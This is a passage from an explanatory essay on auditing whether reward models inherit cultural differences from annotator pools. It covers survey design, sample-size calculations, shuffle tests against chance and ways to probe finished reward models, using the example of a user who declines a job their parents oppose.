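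Each area of life also needs the opposite act, such as accepting a job that the parents object to. Otherwise a developer couldn't tell annotators who side with parents from annotators who are wary of new jobs. Ten areas with two acts each would give 20 scenarios. Each annotator should see only one version of each scenario, because someone who saw two versions could guess what the test was about.

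### Asking about the user and the assistant separately

For every request, annotators would answer four questions:

1. Does the user have the relevant facts right?
2. Does the user want what this decision will lead to?
3. Would the user stand by the decision later?
4. Should the assistant give Response A or Response B?

The first three questions replace "Is the user making a mistake?", which people can understand in several ways. The separate questions also allow for mixed cases, such as a user who gives up a job so that their parents will keep paying a sibling's school fees. That user may not want the outcome but still stand by the decision. Each question needs a "can't tell" option, since Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when people can say they don't know.

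The fourth question has to be separate because people can agree that someone is mistaken and disagree about what to do. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Free to Fail?*, with two experiments on more than 14,000 Americans. Each participant decided whether to intervene for a stranger who was choosing between a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10. Participants learned that the stranger had the odds wrong and would prefer the $4 if they knew the correct odds. In the first experiment, about 85% of those who could tell the stranger the correct odds did so, but only about a third of those who could take the choice away and hand over the $4 did.

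It made little difference to these participants whether the stranger had miscalculated the odds or had received wrong information; the kind of help on offer mattered much more. Response A leaves the user free to refuse the job, so it resembles telling the stranger the odds. A developer could add a third response that declines to write the letter, to test whether a pool also supports stronger intervention.

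Willingness to intervene may differ between countries. For *Paternalism Across the World*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues surveyed about 60,000 people in 58 countries. Globally, people preferred soft intervention to hard, but views varied strikingly both between and within countries. The study's registration, *Paternalistic Preferences Across the World* (2022), mentions attitudes to government interventions, and people may want something different from an assistant than from a government.

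Separate questions can also reveal differences between annotator pools that cancel out in the labels. For example, one pool may see fewer mistakes than another but be more willing to intervene. Reward models trained on the two pools might give similar scores on requests where these differences cancel out and still diverge on others.

The order of the questions also matters. Annotators who have just considered whether the user will regret the decision may choose A more often than they normally would. Annotators who choose first may answer the other questions in a way that justifies their choice. The developer could randomly assign half of each pool to choose between A and B for all 20 requests before seeing the other questions, and the other half to answer those questions for all 20 requests before choosing. Only the first half's choices resemble ordinary preference labels, so the developer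 should train the reward models only on those.

### How many annotators to ask

Suppose the developer wants to detect a difference between a pool in which 45% see a mistake and one in which 55% do. This is slightly smaller than the 44% and 56% in the earlier example based on Korean and American students. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of independent ratings needed from each pool is:

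n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

On the bell curve, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.55, n is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390.

Ratings from the same person aren't independent, because someone who sees a mistake in one request is more likely to see one in the next. If each annotator gives k ratings and any two of them correlate at ρ, the developer has to multiply n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 20 ratings per annotator and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each pool needs about 1,130 ratings, or 57 annotators. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a small pilot study could replace with a measured value.

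| Ratings per annotator | Annotators per pool | Ratings per pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 4 | 127 | 508 |
| 20 | 57 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,300 |

Asking each person for 100 ratings instead of 20 nearly quadruples the total number of ratings but reduces each pool by only 14 annotators. The second row matters for the matched scenarios because annotators who judge 20 requests spread evenly over the five versions each give only four ratings on the duty version. Comparing the pools on that version alone would need 127 people in each.

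Detecting smaller differences requires many more ratings. Telling 48% from 52% takes about 2,450 independent ratings per pool, or about 355 annotators who give 20 ratings each.

The number of scenarios matters too, because the details of a case can affect moral judgments about as much as the overall difference between cultures does. Suppose the gap between the pools averages 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 15 points across scenarios. If the developer uses 20 scenarios and wants to generalize to other requests of this kind, the chance of detecting the gap falls from 80% to about 53%. With 100 scenarios, it is about 73%.

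### Training a reward model on each pool

The developer next trains one reward model on each pool's choices, keeping the requests, the number of annotators and labels, and the settings the same. Ali and colleagues came closest to this when they trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups, but they adjusted language models directly instead of training reward models. They repeated the comparison on seven starting models.

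Both reward models need to start from the same language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained one reward model from Meta's Llama and another from Google's Gemma on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. This gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Someone who used Llama for one pool and Gemma for the other could easily mistake this difference for a tilt.

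The models will probably need more labels than the survey does. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to substantially reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, while Ali and colleagues found differences between groups with only 5,475 ratings of each quality across all participants. Nobody knows how many labels it would take to reveal a tilt.

If the two reward models turn out alike, the training may have been too weak. Oh and colleagues tested their country models separately on the comparisons where a country's annotators disagreed with a general reward model. After ordinary training on a country's labels, the smaller of their two models had learned from that country's annotators, but it still picked their preferred response in only 27% of these comparisons. The developer should therefore check that each reward model can predict the choices of people from its own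 pool whose labels were left out of its training.

The developer should also keep whole subjects out of training. If models trained only on requests about jobs and money differ on requests about surgery, the annotators' habits have spread to a subject they never labelled.

For each held-out request x, the developer then calculates the score gap:

g(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Demir and colleagues point out that raw scores for different requests are not comparable, so the gap is necessary. Response A could score 3 on the duty version and 5 on the false-belief version for no meaningful reason.

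Comparing gaps across the versions can suggest why models differ. This table shows three invented reward models.

| Version | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Duty to others | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Stable taste | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

Model Y differs from Model X only on the duty version, which could mean that its annotators were less inclined to see deference to parents as a mistake. Model Z's gaps are all 0.6 lower than Model X's, which suggests that its annotators were less willing to question any decision. The duty version alone would barely distinguish Y from Z, since both score B higher. But Model Y could also come from annotators who dislike intervening in family matters but not in other decisions, so the developer still needs the answers to the first three questions.

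### Comparing the difference with chance

Two reward models trained on different people's labels will always differ a little. To find out how much difference to expect by chance, the developer can randomly divide all the annotators into two groups of the original sizes, train a model on each group, and measure the difference again. If the real pools produce a larger difference than all 19 such random divisions, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 20. This requires training 38 extra reward models, which is practical if they are small.

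In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues show why this comparison is worth the expense. They trained models to predict how each of 5,002 American annotators would label online comments for toxicity. In some versions, annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation shared part of the model. In others, annotators were assigned to these groups at random. The models with real groups predicted no better than those with random ones. For women, they scored 62.3 out of 100 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

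The groups may still have labelled comments differently. The models had already learned from each annotator's own labels, so the annotator's group may have added no information. Without the random groups, though, the researchers could have mistaken any improvement from making the model larger for an effect of demographics.

The developer should keep each annotator's labels together when shuffling them between the pools. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), a method for finding groups that label differently, reassigns raters' demographic profiles and leaves their ratings in place, because one person's ratings depend on one another. Shuffling labels individually would separate these related ratings and make chance differences look too small. In the sample-size example with 20 ratings per annotator, the typical chance difference between the pools' labels would look about 1.7 times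 too small.

Before training any models, the developer can test the labels, where thousands of shuffles take little computing time. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used 5,000 shuffles to test whether annotators have consistent personal habits when they explain their labels. Annotators' identities accounted for 3.9% of the variation in the explanations' features on average, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. The effect was small, but shuffling almost never produced one as large. If a similar test finds no difference between two pools' labels, training dozens of reward models is probably not worthwhile.

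The developer should choose the main comparison in advance, because an audit with several versions, areas and questions will produce some low p-values by chance. Recruiting pools with similar age, education and annotation experience also helps, because otherwise a statistically significant difference could come from those factors rather than from where the annotators live.

Even a clear difference between the pools' models doesn't prove that annotators' ideas about mistakes caused it. To test that, the developer could regroup the annotators by their answers to the first three questions, regardless of nationality, and train one reward model on those who see many mistakes and another on those who see few. If these two models differ more than the national ones did, how annotators interpret the user probably matters more than their country. The developer could also retrain the national models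 on samples in which equal shares of each pool saw a mistake. If the difference then disappears, those interpretations are the likely explanation.

### Probing a finished reward model

Outside researchers can rarely run the full audit, because companies seldom release annotators' labels or say who the annotators were. They can still test a finished reward model if they can get scores from it. They would score both responses to every version of each scenario, calculate the gap between the two scores, and see which details shift it towards A. If the parents' objection shifts it almost as much as a misread salary does, the model is treating deference to parents much like an error.

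The researchers could also vary who the user is. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) adds phrases such as "I am a woman" to the start of otherwise identical responses and checks whether the reward model's preference shifts. In this audit, it would be more natural for the user to mention in the request that they live in, for example, Seoul or Chicago. A change in the gap between A and B would suggest that the model treats the same decision differently for different users. The raw scores would again be misleading, since Demir and colleagues found that one widely used reward model scored the same response higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

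Some developers use a language model as the judge, and it may not output scores. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the probability the judge assigned to each response. Researchers could also have the judge choose between responses A and B many times, swapping their order.

Christian and colleagues use a broader probe, which scores every word in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question. When they asked for "the greatest thing ever", a model built on Gemma scored variations of "love" highest, and one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Researchers could also ask why the user refused the job and see whether "fear" scores higher than "loyalty". One word is a crude explanation, so the probe would be better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

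None of these probes can show that annotators caused a tilt. Christian and colleagues class "family" as a relationship word, so a model built on Gemma might favour B regardless of who labelled its data, though nobody has tested this. Written principles, instructions to annotators and the mix of training requests could also produce the gap.

Researchers can rule out some explanations if the original language model is public. Christian and colleagues found the contrast between love and freedom in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to words before any reward training. If the original model already assigns B a much higher probability than A on the duty version, the annotators may have contributed little. If the preference appears only after reward training, something in that training caused it, but that could still be the instructions rather than the annotators who followed them.

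Comparing the model's gaps with survey answers from several countries is also not enough to show where its annotators came from, because a model can resemble Indian opinion on these requests without having had any Indian annotators.

### What to do about a tilt

If the audit finds a tilt, the easiest response is to have the assistant ask the user. Before writing the letter, it could ask whether the user is happy with the decision, or mention that the salary in the offer is higher than the one they quoted. The experiments with the $4 choice suggest that most Americans approve of giving information in this way. But asking about a preference can also create it. A user who had barely thought about their parents' role might answer differently depending on whether the assistant mentioned the parents or the career first.

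Developers could also record annotators' views of the user separately from the response they prefer, then train one model to estimate whether the user is mistaken and another to judge how to help. They could then try to correct one model without changing the other. Ali and colleagues' results are mixed on whether two kinds of judgment can be separated this way. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, but training on toxicity ratings did raise it compared with no training. The main objection is the cost of having annotators answer four questions instead of one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full checks of annotators' answers are expensive, but argue that even a small set of repeated items would be informative. Developers could similarly ask the extra questions about only a sample of requests.

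If the pools disagree and both views seem reasonable, a developer could train a separate reward model for each country, as Oh and colleagues did. But a user may not defer to their parents even if most people in their country would. Orlikowski and colleagues call inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average the ecological fallacy. Separate models would make this error, and it would most harm people who already disagree with those around them.

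Finally, the developer could write explicit rules, such as "correct any factual error, then help with whatever the user decides". Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should help negotiate them. Annotators would then judge whether a response met the standards instead of which response they preferred. Ali and colleagues object that principles fixed in advance can impose a narrow set of values. For example, a rule telling assistants to question any decision made under family pressure would apply one view of the refused job to every user, including those whose parents had only given welcome advice.
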